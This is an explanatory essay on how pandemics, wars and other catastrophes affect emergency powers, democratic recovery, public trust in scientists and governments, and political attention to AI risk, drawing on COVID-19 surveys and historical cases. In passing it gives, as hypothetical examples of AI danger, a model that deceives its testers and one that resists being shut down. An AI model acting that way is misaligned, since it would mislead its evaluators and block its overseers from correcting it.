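COVID-19 was the largest test of emergency powers in a pandemic. About half the world's governments declared a state of emergency in the first half of 2020. On 30 March, Hungary's parliament let Orbán rule by decree with no time limit. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, published that spring, listed 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline.

V-Dem then tracked seven kinds of violation in 144 countries, including discrimination, abusive enforcement and limits on legislatures or the media. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) combined these violations into a score from 0 (no violations) to 1. The number of countries in each group changed as follows.

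| Violations | April–June 2020 | April–June 2021 | Worst quarter for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 | 13 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 | 30 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 | 57 |
| Major | 37 | 19 | 44 |

The average score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 over the year. Of the 44 countries with major violations, 30 were not democracies. The United States scored 0.20 at its worst, just inside the moderate group. Even so, 98 governments placed major limits on the media at some point, and 39 placed moderate or major limits on their legislatures. In 2021, many still had emergency measures with no end date.

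V-Dem explains that the score measures whether a government's response to COVID-19 broke democratic standards, not how democratic the country was. A government could stop violating those standards after it had already weakened its opponents. Later research is mixed. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a literature review, cites studies that found the pandemic worsened existing democratic decline in countries including El Salvador, India and Indonesia, and others that found no such effect in the Czech Republic or Slovakia.

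Courts helped where leaders obeyed them. In Lesotho, the prime minister suspended parliament in March 2020, but the High Court ruled this illegal and parliament met again. Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, judges ruled three times against arbitrary arrests, but President Nayib Bukele ignored the rulings, and his allies removed the judges in May 2021. Peltz likewise finds that abuse is less likely where a country has an independent high court and opposition parties strong enough to investigate the government.

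Elections mostly went ahead during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on time. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date. New Zealand ended its national state of emergency after seven weeks and held a general election that October.

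A democracy can also return to normal after a much longer war. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, because Parliament repeatedly extended its term during the Second World War. Two months after Germany surrendered, voters removed Winston Churchill, who had led the country to victory. The United States was slower to end some of its emergency powers. President Truman declared an emergency during the Korean War in 1950, and its legal effects lasted until 1978.

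Companies that a government takes over may be harder to restore than elections. The United States took control of its railways in 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920. Britain also gave up wartime control of its railways, but Parliament then merged about 120 companies into four. The railways stayed much the same under government control, but a merged AI project might develop far more capable systems during the emergency. Its leaders could then argue that splitting it up or returning it to private owners had become too dangerous.

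### Would democracy and good values recover after a collapse?

A large enough catastrophe could destroy governments instead of strengthening them, so it would matter what kind of institutions replaced them. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series by the philosopher William MacAskill, separates humanity's chance of surviving this century from how good the future will be if it does. A catastrophe that billions of people survived could still leave them with a much worse future.

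Nick Beckstead argued in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) that a severe catastrophe could push civilisation onto a worse long-term path. He thought social progress might stall or reverse, and that open societies might lose power relative to authoritarian ones, especially if the most important regions suffered most. In 2025, MacAskill similarly thought a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies, and he expected the survivors' culture to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas.

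OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, thinks both of them are too confident. The essay, written in September 2025, describes a scenario in which a country losing the race to build AI starts a war that causes a severe nuclear winter and cuts the world's population to under a billion. That is far worse than most of the catastrophes people might survive. In a milder one, democracies would have to get through an emergency, but not start again from nothing.

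Nuclear weapons would hit the United States and Europe, but Russia and China would suffer badly too. OscarD expects Australia, New Zealand and southern South America to do best, perhaps along with South Africa. These places are unusually democratic, so democracies might make up a larger share of the surviving countries than they do of all countries today. The evidence is thin and comes partly from AI chatbots' answers, though published research on islands also favours Australia and New Zealand.

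Even if that is right, the surviving democracies might not be the countries that finish building AI. Australia could not make its own advanced chips, and China might lead in AI after a war between the United States and Russia. For AI, which country rebuilds the chip industry first matters more than how many democracies survive.

MacAskill's next argument is that today's world is more democratic than we should expect if history ran again. OscarD partly agrees, but thinks a recovered civilisation would still probably be democratic. If inclusive political institutions help an economy grow, as the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail*, democratic communities should recover faster and gain more influence. Survivors would also remember democracy and might want it back, at least if recovery took decades or centuries instead of thousands of years. Brian Tomasik's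 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk also cites Acemoglu and Robinson as a reason to think a fairly humane culture might re-emerge even after a very deep collapse.

The growth argument would be weaker in a ruined world. Democracies grew rich partly through trade and investment, and a government that could force people to repair power stations might recover faster in the first ten years. Nobody has observed modern democracies and dictatorships rebuilding without outside help.

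OscarD also tried to count how often democracy had arisen independently. An AI model, Claude, listed 74 major civilisations and scored how democratic each one was and how much earlier democracies had influenced it. OscarD checked only the borderline cases. This produced about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois in North America and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. OscarD concludes that democracy is rare, but less rare than expected, and that at least one of a few dozen separate societies would probably develop some democratic features.

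The arithmetic supports that conclusion if we take the count at face value. Four out of 74 is about 5.4 per cent. If each of n isolated societies had that chance of becoming democratic:

chance of at least one democracy = 1 − (70/74)^n

This gives a 49 per cent chance of at least one democracy among 12 societies and an 86 per cent chance among 36. But many of the 74 civilisations influenced one another, so they were not 74 independent trials. They also lasted for centuries, and the survivors might not have that long before advanced AI arrived. OscarD calls the evidence weak and notes that industrialisation might have produced democracy anyway. One small democracy among 36 societies would also have little influence on AI if another society led its development.

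OscarD believes that moral progress has been real, even though people in every period tend to think their own values are unusually good, which should make us suspicious when we think so too. OscarD expects some of this progress to be lost after a collapse, but survivors would inherit many current beliefs, such as that slavery is wrong. Ruthless people might do best in the first months by taking other people's food, but cooperative communities might do better over several years.

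This last point has some historical support. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a literature review on the collapse of societies, reports that societies with wider political participation tended to recover better from past catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions. Those societies did not have nuclear-armed enemies, though. People who cooperate within a town can still hate the country that bombed it, and cooperation between countries matters more for AI than local cooperation does.

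MacAskill also suggests that a catastrophe might teach survivors to be more careful with dangerous technology. Both he and OscarD expect this effect to be small, and OscarD adds that survivors might instead be more suspicious of other countries. OscarD expects values to be about as good as today's and democracy to be somewhat less common. This view is a reasonable challenge to the certainty that values would decline, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a decline.

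### What happens if AI arrives before recovery

Bad values and regimes have always been temporary because dictators die, their supporters quarrel, and children reject their parents' beliefs. Advanced AI could instead make a regime or set of values extremely hard to reverse, which is called lock-in. An AI police force would not desert, and AI systems that kept the same goals could enforce a founder's wishes long after the founder died.

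David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, argued in a comment on OscarD's essay that even if democracy and good values would eventually recover, a catastrophe could first make permanent global totalitarianism more likely. Developers might also build AI while values were temporarily worse, and those values could shape what the AI was trained to pursue. Survivors who would otherwise have become more tolerant within 30 years might then never do so.

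A simple formula shows why timing matters. Suppose a catastrophe lowers the quality of values and institutions by d units, and half of any remaining loss disappears every h years. If advanced AI then locks in whatever exists after t years:

permanent loss = d × 2^(−t/h)

The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that AI was five years away, and that a severe pandemic would delay it by one year and a large nuclear war by twenty.

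| Case | Initial loss (d) | Years to recover half (h) | Years until AI (t) | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Same pandemic, AI much further away | 10 | 10 | 25 | 1.8 |
| Large nuclear war, fast recovery | 40 | 10 | 25 | 7.1 |
| Large nuclear war, slow recovery | 40 | 20 | 25 | 16.8 |

In this example, a war damages values four times as much as a pandemic but does only slightly more permanent harm, because it also delays AI and gives people time to recover. So a modest loss of freedom could matter a great deal if it happened just before advanced AI arrived. The benefit of delay disappears if recovery is slow, and it might be very slow after a nuclear war, because famine, revenge and fear of another attack could keep emergency governments in power for a generation.

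Lock-in is not certain either. Rival AI powers might prevent any one regime from controlling the world, and developers might build systems that let people change their minds later. But the longer an emergency government keeps control of advanced AI, the less it has to fear from the elections and courts that would normally remove it.

### Could a stronger central authority help?

Most writers on this subject treat concentrated power as a danger, but a minority think it might make AI safer, because coordination is easier when fewer people have to agree. A government with emergency powers could stop every dangerous training run in the country on the same day, move chips to alignment research and ignore companies that objected. Having fewer competitors can also make a race safer, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Two leaders who controlled all advanced AI in their countries could agree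 to slow down without persuading dozens of companies.

In arms control, for example, President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither waited for a treaty or for his legislature. This worked because both men wanted to reduce the danger and each could give the order.

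It also shows the weakness of relying on central authority. There were no inspections, so the United States could not verify how fully Moscow kept its promises. Secret AI projects would be even harder to verify. A ruler whom no court or parliament can restrain can also easily cancel a promise. Governments that broke democratic standards more during COVID-19 did not have lower reported death rates, although some may have hidden deaths.

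A leader with emergency powers would help AI safety only by choosing to be cautious. After a nuclear attack, that leader would be under great pressure to build AI weapons quickly, and fewer people would be able to object. It would be safer to give officials the power to halt dangerous AI work while legislators and judges controlled how that power was used and how long it lasted. Governments would have to set this up before a catastrophe, while legislatures still had time to debate it and courts could enforce it.

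## Public trust in science and government after a pandemic

Most people cannot check a warning about AI for themselves. Someone who hears that a new model deceives its testers, or could help a terrorist make a virus, has to decide whether to believe the experts who examined it. Voters who do not believe them are unlikely to support a law that delays useful products. Companies and governments also have to accept evaluators' findings before they will act on them, unless somebody can force them to.

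A pandemic tests the same kind of trust, because officials ask people to change their lives on scientists' advice about a danger most cannot see at first. People who decide the advice was bad or dishonest may be slower to believe the next warning. Surveys show how trust in scientists, doctors and governments changed during COVID-19, but what those changes imply for AI is mostly inference.

### American scientists and doctors

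Pollsters have regularly asked Americans how much confidence they have in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". The table adds the percentages who answered "a great deal" and "a fair amount". It uses rounded figures from Pew Research Center (2026), so some totals may be off by a percentage point.

| Group | May–June 2016 | April 2020 | Autumn 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
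| Scientists | 76% | 87% | 73% | 77% |
| Medical scientists | 84% | 89% | 78% | 79% |
| The military | 79% | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| Business leaders | 41% | 48% | 35% | 36% |
| Elected officials | 27% | 36% | 25% | 28% |

Confidence in scientists fell by 14 points in three and a half years and then recovered slightly. The October 2025 survey asked only half of its 5,111 adult respondents about scientists, so sampling error could account for much of the recovery. The measured change also depends on the starting date. Confidence was already 86 per cent in January 2019, so Americans lost trust during the pandemic, but they ended up about where they had been in 2016.

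Republicans account for most of the loss. According to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, the share of Republicans with confidence in scientists fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021. Republicans and people who lean towards the party make up nearly half of American adults, so this alone would lower the national figure by about 10 points, which is as much as it fell over that period. In October 2025, 90 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans had confidence in scientists.

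Trust in doctors seems to have fallen much further. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) analysed 582,634 survey responses from 443,455 American adults. The share who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5 per cent in April 2020 to 40.1 per cent in January 2024, and it fell by a large amount in every social group.

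This result conflicts less with the other surveys than it seems to, because Perlis and colleagues counted only the highest of four answers. In spring and summer 2023, 42 per cent of people trusted doctors and hospitals a lot, but another 47 per cent had some trust and only 3 per cent had none. Many Americans had moved from strong trust to moderate trust. Confidence in scientists changed similarly, with the share who had "a great deal" of it falling from 39 per cent in April 2020 to 28 per cent in October 2025.

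Two features of the survey on doctors may have exaggerated the fall. The respondents came from commercial internet panels, not a random sample. The question also changed: until August 2022 it was about trusting doctors to handle COVID-19, and after that about trusting them to do what is right in general. Perlis and colleagues put both versions to 4,001 people and found that the answers correlated strongly, but people could still give consistently lower answers to one version. The decline began before the wording changed, so the new wording cannot explain all of it.

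In 2023, 86 per cent of people who trusted doctors and hospitals a lot had received a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 68 per cent of everyone else. When the researchers asked 200 people with little or no trust for their reasons, the most common complaint, made about 70 times, was that doctors and hospitals put money before patients. The count is approximate because an AI model sorted the answers into themes.

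Other polls also suggest that trust weakened but did not collapse. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that in the General Social Survey, the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80 per cent from 1973 to 2024, but the share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022. Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,000 adults in which 68 per cent agreed at least somewhat that they trusted science and scientists, and 14 per cent disagreed. This poll asked a different question, so its result does not show that trust has fallen since October 2025.

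People can also lose confidence in scientists but still support science. In October 2025, 84 per cent of Americans told Pew Research Center that government spending on research is usually worthwhile, up from 78 per cent two years earlier.

### Trust in other countries

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Its trust score combined 12 questions and ran from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.62, and no country had a low score overall. A single survey cannot show whether trust has risen or fallen, so this result is consistent with the American decline. The ranking of countries is uncertain because people in different places may understand the questions differently.

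Respondents were more confident in scientists' ability than in their motives. While 78 per cent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57 per cent thought most of them were honest, and 42 per cent thought they paid attention to other people's views. The public might likewise trust an AI researcher to understand a model more than they trust her to be open about its dangers, especially if she works for the company selling it.

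Americans' trust in scientists splits along political lines, but Cologna and colleagues found no clear link between politics and trust in scientists in most of the countries surveyed. In some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more. Cologna and colleagues suggest that the attitudes of political leaders may explain these differences better than ideology does. If so, a pandemic would not necessarily make AI warnings a partisan issue, but leaders who attacked scientists during the pandemic could make that outcome more likely.

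Results from China differ most from the American ones. Perlis and colleagues cite a large Chinese study in which trust in doctors rose markedly during COVID-19. *The impact of major public health emergencies on Trust in Government*, which uses Chinese data going back to the SARS outbreak of 2003, concludes that COVID-19 may not seriously damage trust in government. Some Chinese respondents may have been unwilling to criticise their government to an interviewer. But if trust really did hold up in China and fall in the United States, another pandemic could leave the two leading AI powers with very different levels of public trust.

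### How long the damage lasts

COVID-19 seems to have raised trust in some governments at first. *Revenge of the experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2021) cites a survey of 15 European countries in which lockdowns were associated with a 2 per cent rise in trust in government. Political scientists call this effect rallying round the flag. It is hard to see in Americans' trust in elected officials, which stood at 36 per cent in January 2019, April 2020 and November 2020, then fell to 24 per cent by December 2021.

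Earlier epidemics provide evidence about longer-term effects on trust. Psychologists have argued that people form lasting political attitudes mainly between the ages of 18 and 25. In *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024) therefore measured what share of the population epidemics had affected when each person was that age. They combined a database of epidemics since 1970 with polls of about 750,000 people in 142 countries from 2006 to 2018. Comparing people of different ages within a country helps to separate the effect of an epidemic from the effect of problems that lower everyone's trust, such as a corruption scandal.

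People with the highest exposure were 5.1 percentage points less likely than those with none to have confidence in their government. They were also 6.2 points less likely to approve of the country's leader and 7.2 points less likely to believe that elections were honest. Epidemics at other ages had no similar effect, and neither did diseases that do not spread from person to person, which makes it more likely that the epidemics themselves caused the distrust.

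The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka's slides for *The Political Scar of Epidemics* include a stricter analysis that compares only people interviewed in the same country in the same year. It reduces the estimates by about 50 to 70 per cent. Applying those reductions to the headline figures would leave falls of roughly 1.6 points for confidence in government, 1.8 for approval of the leader and 3.8 for belief in honest elections.

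The effect on a whole country would be smaller still. If one adult in eight is between 18 and 25 during an epidemic, a loss of 5.1 points in that group lowers the national average by about 0.6 points. The loss is up to four times larger while people are still close to those ages, so the national average could fall by up to about 2.5 points. COVID-19 disrupted far more lives than most of the epidemics in the data, so its effect could be greater. Saka (2021) says in *The political scar of epidemics* that the distrust lasts at least two decades. People who were students in 2020 might therefore still be less trusting in 2040, when many will be running companies and government departments.

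Epidemics also seem to damage trust in scientists. In *Revenge of the experts*, Eichengreen and colleagues applied the same method to a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries. People with the highest exposure to epidemics between the ages of 18 and 25 were 11 percentage points less likely to trust scientists, although they valued science itself as much as others did. The effect came from people with little scientific education. They may have seen experts contradict each other in public and taken this for dishonesty, but the study had no data on past scientific communication to test the idea. AI experts also disagree openly about how dangerous their field is, so the same misunderstanding could arise even without a pandemic.

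How well a government handles an epidemic affects how much people trust it afterward. The loss of political trust was more than twice as large under weak governments, and Saka reports that it appeared in democracies but not in autocracies. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, by contrast, trust in government rose in the worst-affected areas, especially where the authorities responded strongly. Koren and Weidmann (2025), in *Infectious disease outbreaks drive political mistrust*, studied outbreaks in dozens of African countries and found that trust in the president, parliament and ruling party fell by an average of about 0.2 points on the survey's scale. A competent response can prevent this loss of trust, but governments do not usually manage one.

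Nobody surveyed trust before and after the 1918 influenza. Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, in *Epidemics and Trust*, estimated it from the descendants of people who had moved to the United States, because children partly inherit their parents' attitudes. Families who emigrated after 1918 had lived through the influenza in their home countries, while those who left earlier had not. Aassve and colleagues estimated when each family had moved from the respondent's birth year and the number of generations in America. They then compared the change in trust across 18 home countries with different death rates:

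effect = (trust after − trust before) in a badly hit country − (trust after − trust before) in a mildly hit one

Aassve and colleagues found that each extra death per thousand people goes with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share who say most people can be trusted. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that share falls from 40 to 30 per cent among families from a badly hit country, and from 40 to 37 per cent among families from a mildly hit one. The first fall is 7 points larger, so if the badly hit country had five more deaths per thousand people, each extra death per thousand goes with a fall of 1.4 points.

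This measurement is very indirect. The First World War ended during the pandemic, and the United States restricted immigration soon afterwards, so later migrants may have differed from earlier ones in other ways. However, the effect was stronger for countries that had stayed neutral, so the war is less likely to explain it. Aassve and colleagues think people in neutral countries understood the danger better because their newspapers were free of wartime censorship.

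The 1918 result is about trust in other people, on which *The Political Scar of Epidemics* found no effect. Severity may explain the difference, because most epidemics since 1970 have been far smaller than the 1918 influenza. It killed at least 50 million people, many of them young adults, and in rural Kentucky the Red Cross reported people starving because healthy neighbours were afraid to go near them. A pandemic several times deadlier than COVID-19 might make people distrust each other as well as their leaders. If the 1918 relationship held, a pandemic that killed 1 per cent of a population would lower trust in other people by 14 points.

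### Would distrust weaken AI oversight or increase demand for it?

None of these survey questions was about AI, and distrust could push AI policy in either direction. During COVID-19, some people disbelieved warnings about the virus, and others disbelieved assurances that the vaccines were safe. With AI, people might similarly ignore evaluators who call a model dangerous, which would weaken oversight, or doubt those who call it safe, which would make people more cautious.

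AI oversight also needs less cooperation from the public than vaccination does. A vaccination campaign depends on millions of people choosing to get vaccinated, while a law on training frontier models has to bind only a handful of companies. Public opinion matters mainly when legislators decide whether to pass the law and whether to keep it once the companies complain.

In an argument with AI companies, scientists would start with a large advantage in public trust. The share of Americans with confidence in scientists was 39 percentage points higher than the share with confidence in business leaders in April 2020, and 41 points higher in October 2025. Confidence in both groups fell over that period, so COVID-19 did not make business leaders more credible relative to scientists. This advantage is weaker for AI than for medicine because many leading AI scientists work for the companies that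 need oversight.

Distrust of companies can also increase support for regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer, 2010) found that countries where people trust each other less have more regulation, and that people in those countries wanted more of it even when they thought their government was corrupt. Similarly, in American polls on AI in 2024 and 2025, most people worried that the government would regulate AI too little but doubted that it could regulate it well.

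A pandemic that damaged trust would probably not remove public support for AI rules, and might increase it. The greater danger is to the quality of the rules. Good oversight of AI requires officials to make technical judgements, sometimes from evidence they cannot publish. People who distrust officials may prefer simple bans, refuse to pay for expert staff, or reject a decision as soon as it affects a product they like. A partisan split would make this worse, because each new administration could dismiss the last one's evaluators. But 65 per cent of Republicans still have confidence in scientists, so this outcome is avoidable.

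The public would be more likely to believe warnings from people it has less reason to suspect. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* (2026) reports a February survey of 1,650 adults, who had more confidence in health agencies' career scientists than in the agencies' leaders. On specific topics, they had more confidence in professional associations than in the agencies. An AI finding might therefore be more convincing if permanent technical staff published it than if a political appointee announced it. The complaints about money in medicine also suggest that evaluators should not depend on AI companies for income. Governments would need to make these arrangements before a pandemic, since a review that Perlis and colleagues cite found no good evidence that any intervention restores trust in doctors once people have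 lost it.

Public opinion has less influence on whether companies and foreign governments accept an evaluator's findings. Companies respond mainly to laws and penalties. Governments can refuse to let investigators in, and a pandemic can give them a reason to. In early 2021 an international team visited Wuhan to study the origin of COVID-19, and the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) later said the team had struggled to get raw data. That July, China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase, which included audits of laboratories. An agreement to inspect AI laboratories would require similar access, and a government recently blamed for a pandemic would probably be even less willing to grant it.

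## Whether a catastrophe would draw attention to AI risk or away from it

A nuclear war or severe pandemic could leave officials too little time to act on warnings about AI, even warnings they believe. It might also make people take other dangers, including AI, more seriously. Political scientists and psychologists have studied both effects, mostly through oil spills, storms and climate change.

### When a disaster changes policy

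A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that moves a problem up the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon used the idea to explain why governments suddenly act on problems they have ignored for years. In his account, public concern about a problem, experts' work on solutions, and changes in political power or mood mostly develop separately. A "policy window" opens only when all three come together, as Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* explains. A disaster can draw attention to a problem, but somebody must already have a solution, because the window may close within months.

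Thomas Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups then tried to widen or contain the debate. His work suggests that an event is most likely to change policy if there is a ready proposal, an organised group to push it, and a clear link between the event and the remedy.

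The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 met all three conditions. Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, so draft laws already existed. Environmental groups campaigned for them, and it was easy to see how a second hull might keep oil inside a damaged tanker. In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls.

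AI already meets the first two conditions reasonably well. Researchers and campaigners have proposed testing rules, licences and limits on training, although AI companies can also organise to oppose these measures. Whether AI meets the third condition depends on what caused the catastrophe. The table gives rough judgements.

| Catastrophe | Remedy people would probably demand | Link to AI risk |
|---|---|---|
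| Natural pandemic | Vaccines and better detection of outbreaks | Weak; AI may look like part of the cure |
| Leak from a biology laboratory | Stricter rules for laboratories | Weak |
| Virus that someone designed with an AI model's help | Limits on AI models and on sales of synthetic DNA | Strong, if investigators can prove it |
| Nuclear war that leaders started by misjudgement | Arms control, or more weapons | Weak |
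| Nuclear war after an AI system gave a false warning | Removing AI from nuclear command | Strong but narrow |
| War over Taiwan's chip factories | Securing chips and beating the rival | Strong, but it favours speed over safety |

Proof that AI contributed to a catastrophe could take a long time to find. Scientists and governments still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. If a terrorist used an open-weight model on a private computer, investigators might find no record of the model's output, and the opportunity to change policy could pass before anyone established that AI was involved.

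The Taiwan case shows that more attention to AI need not mean more attention to its dangers. A war over chips would bring AI much more news coverage, but as something a country must not let its enemy control. The war might also change who decides AI policy. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use the term "policy monopoly" for a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who decides it. Such monopolies can keep policy unchanged for long periods until they break down, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). A war could end the AI companies' hold on AI policy, but the armed forces are more likely than safety researchers to take their place.

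### How one story pushes out another

Attention to one danger can also reduce attention to another. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television covered the shooting and ignored the storm, whose victims received no US government relief. A similar storm had killed 250 people in India a year earlier, when there was less other news. Television covered that storm, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief money.

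In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The main US networks' evening news covered about 10 per cent of them, and the US government sent relief to about 20 per cent. Simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would be misleading, because worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid, so they needed something that changed a disaster's coverage but was unrelated to its severity.

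They used the amount of other news. For each day they measured how many minutes the networks spent on their top three stories, then averaged this over the 40 days after each disaster. They also used the Olympic Games, which take up a lot of airtime and have no connection with floods or earthquakes abroad. When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes than usual, a disaster was 4 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 3 points less likely to receive relief. If other news affects relief only by displacing coverage, the effect of coverage is:

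effect of coverage on relief = fall in chance of relief / fall in chance of coverage = 3/4 = 0.75

For a disaster that appears on television only when little else is happening, coverage raises the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. Eisensee and Strömberg's fuller calculation gives 68 points, with a standard error of 25. These estimates are imprecise, and using the Olympics alone gives 110 points, which is more than a probability can rise. They also apply only to such borderline cases. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raises the chance of relief by no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters get help anyway and many small ones never do.

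An AI incident that kills nobody would probably be only borderline newsworthy in a year of war or pandemic. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found in 135 million articles from 123 countries that news coverage of foreign disasters depends strongly on the number of deaths. Coverage also favours sudden, visible events such as earthquakes over droughts and extreme heat. When a model deceives its testers, there are no deaths to report and no pictures to show. On the night of O.J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, NBC's evening news covered nothing else, and a nuclear war could fill the news like this for months.

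However, news coverage of one disaster can increase coverage of similar ones. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was about 7 per cent more likely to get coverage if the networks had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, although they had expected that viewers might tire of disasters. An engineered pandemic might therefore make journalists more interested in a report that a new model can help design viruses, and less interested in a report about a model that resists being shut down.

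Deciding on disaster relief is much simpler than regulating AI. For most of the period studied, an ambassador alone could declare a disaster and immediately release up to $25,000. A law needs months of work by many legislators and officials, so a crisis that occupies all of them might hinder a law more than it would hinder relief. A short crisis might hinder it less, because work on the law can resume afterwards.

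### Did COVID-19 make people worry less about climate change?

The psychologist Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat reduces concern about older ones. COVID-19 let researchers test this on concern about climate change, which is a useful comparison for AI risk because both require governments to make sacrifices now to prevent much larger harm later.

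Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, asked the same 1,858 British people about climate change in April 2019 and June 2020. Of four measures of how serious they thought it was, three did not change significantly and one fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Three months into lockdown, 55 per cent thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future and 33 per cent thought COVID-19 was. They were almost evenly divided on which was the bigger threat to the UK's future.

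People's online posts changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also examined 124 million British tweets and found that the share mentioning "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in the United States shared 80 per cent less climate content on Facebook as COVID-19 spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

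*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) concluded that worry about climate change also fell. In nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021, when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, people tweeted less about climate change, and the tweets they did post about it expressed less fear and anger. But tweets may not reflect how worried people are. If the people most worried about the climate post about the pandemic instead, the remaining climate tweets will look calmer even though nobody has become less worried.

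The two sets of results fit together if attention is more limited than worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured both in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more concerned about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The loss of attention may also be temporary. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) examined nearly 24 million tweets and found that the link between COVID-19 and calmer climate tweets was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

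War might make the people it hurts most more worried about other dangers. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56 per cent were highly worried about weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those it had affected least. They suggest that people who have seen their society's basic systems fail find other failures easier to imagine. But the survey took place only once, and anxious people may give high ratings both to the war's effect on their lives and to their worry about the weather. They also cite an experiment on Europeans outside the war, in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies.

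If AI follows the same pattern, people would still fear it after a catastrophe, but they and their governments would have less time to do anything about it. Evensen and colleagues think climate change had become a permanent worry for many British people by 2020, whereas earlier research found that concern about it fell during the 2008 recession. Concern about AI may be as easy to displace as concern about the climate was in 2008, because many people have only recently begun to think about AI's dangers. No study has tested this.

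### What earlier crises left behind

Catastrophes have led to lasting international agreements, but mostly about whatever had just caused the harm. Some of the best-known agreements followed near misses.

| Event | Main reform on the same danger | Time taken | Reform on other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | United Nations | Charter signed before the war ended | Plan to control atomic energy failed |
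| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 (near miss) | Hotline and Partial Test Ban Treaty | 8 and 9 months | None of similar importance |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Two treaties on warning and assistance after nuclear accidents | 5 months | May have helped nuclear arms control |
| COVID-19 | WHO Pandemic Agreement | Over five years to adopt, and not yet open for signature | None of similar importance |

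The Allies planned the United Nations during the Second World War, so they had a proposal ready when it ended. Fifty countries signed the charter in June 1945, six weeks before Hiroshima, and it has no provisions on atomic weapons. In January 1946 the General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on atomic energy, and that June the United States proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the Americans kept their bombs, and the talks had failed by 1948. The two countries did not agree to control atomic technology together, even though they had just seen it used at the end of the deadliest war in history.

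The United States and the Soviet Union did better after a near miss, the Cuban missile crisis. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the crisis, which made the need for a direct line obvious, and the two governments agreed on one in June 1963. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had worked on a test ban since 1958, so they again had a proposal ready. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections.

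A near miss that leaders know about frightens them without killing the people who would have to negotiate or giving either side a reason for revenge. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The public heard about the incident only in the 1990s, and it led to no treaty.

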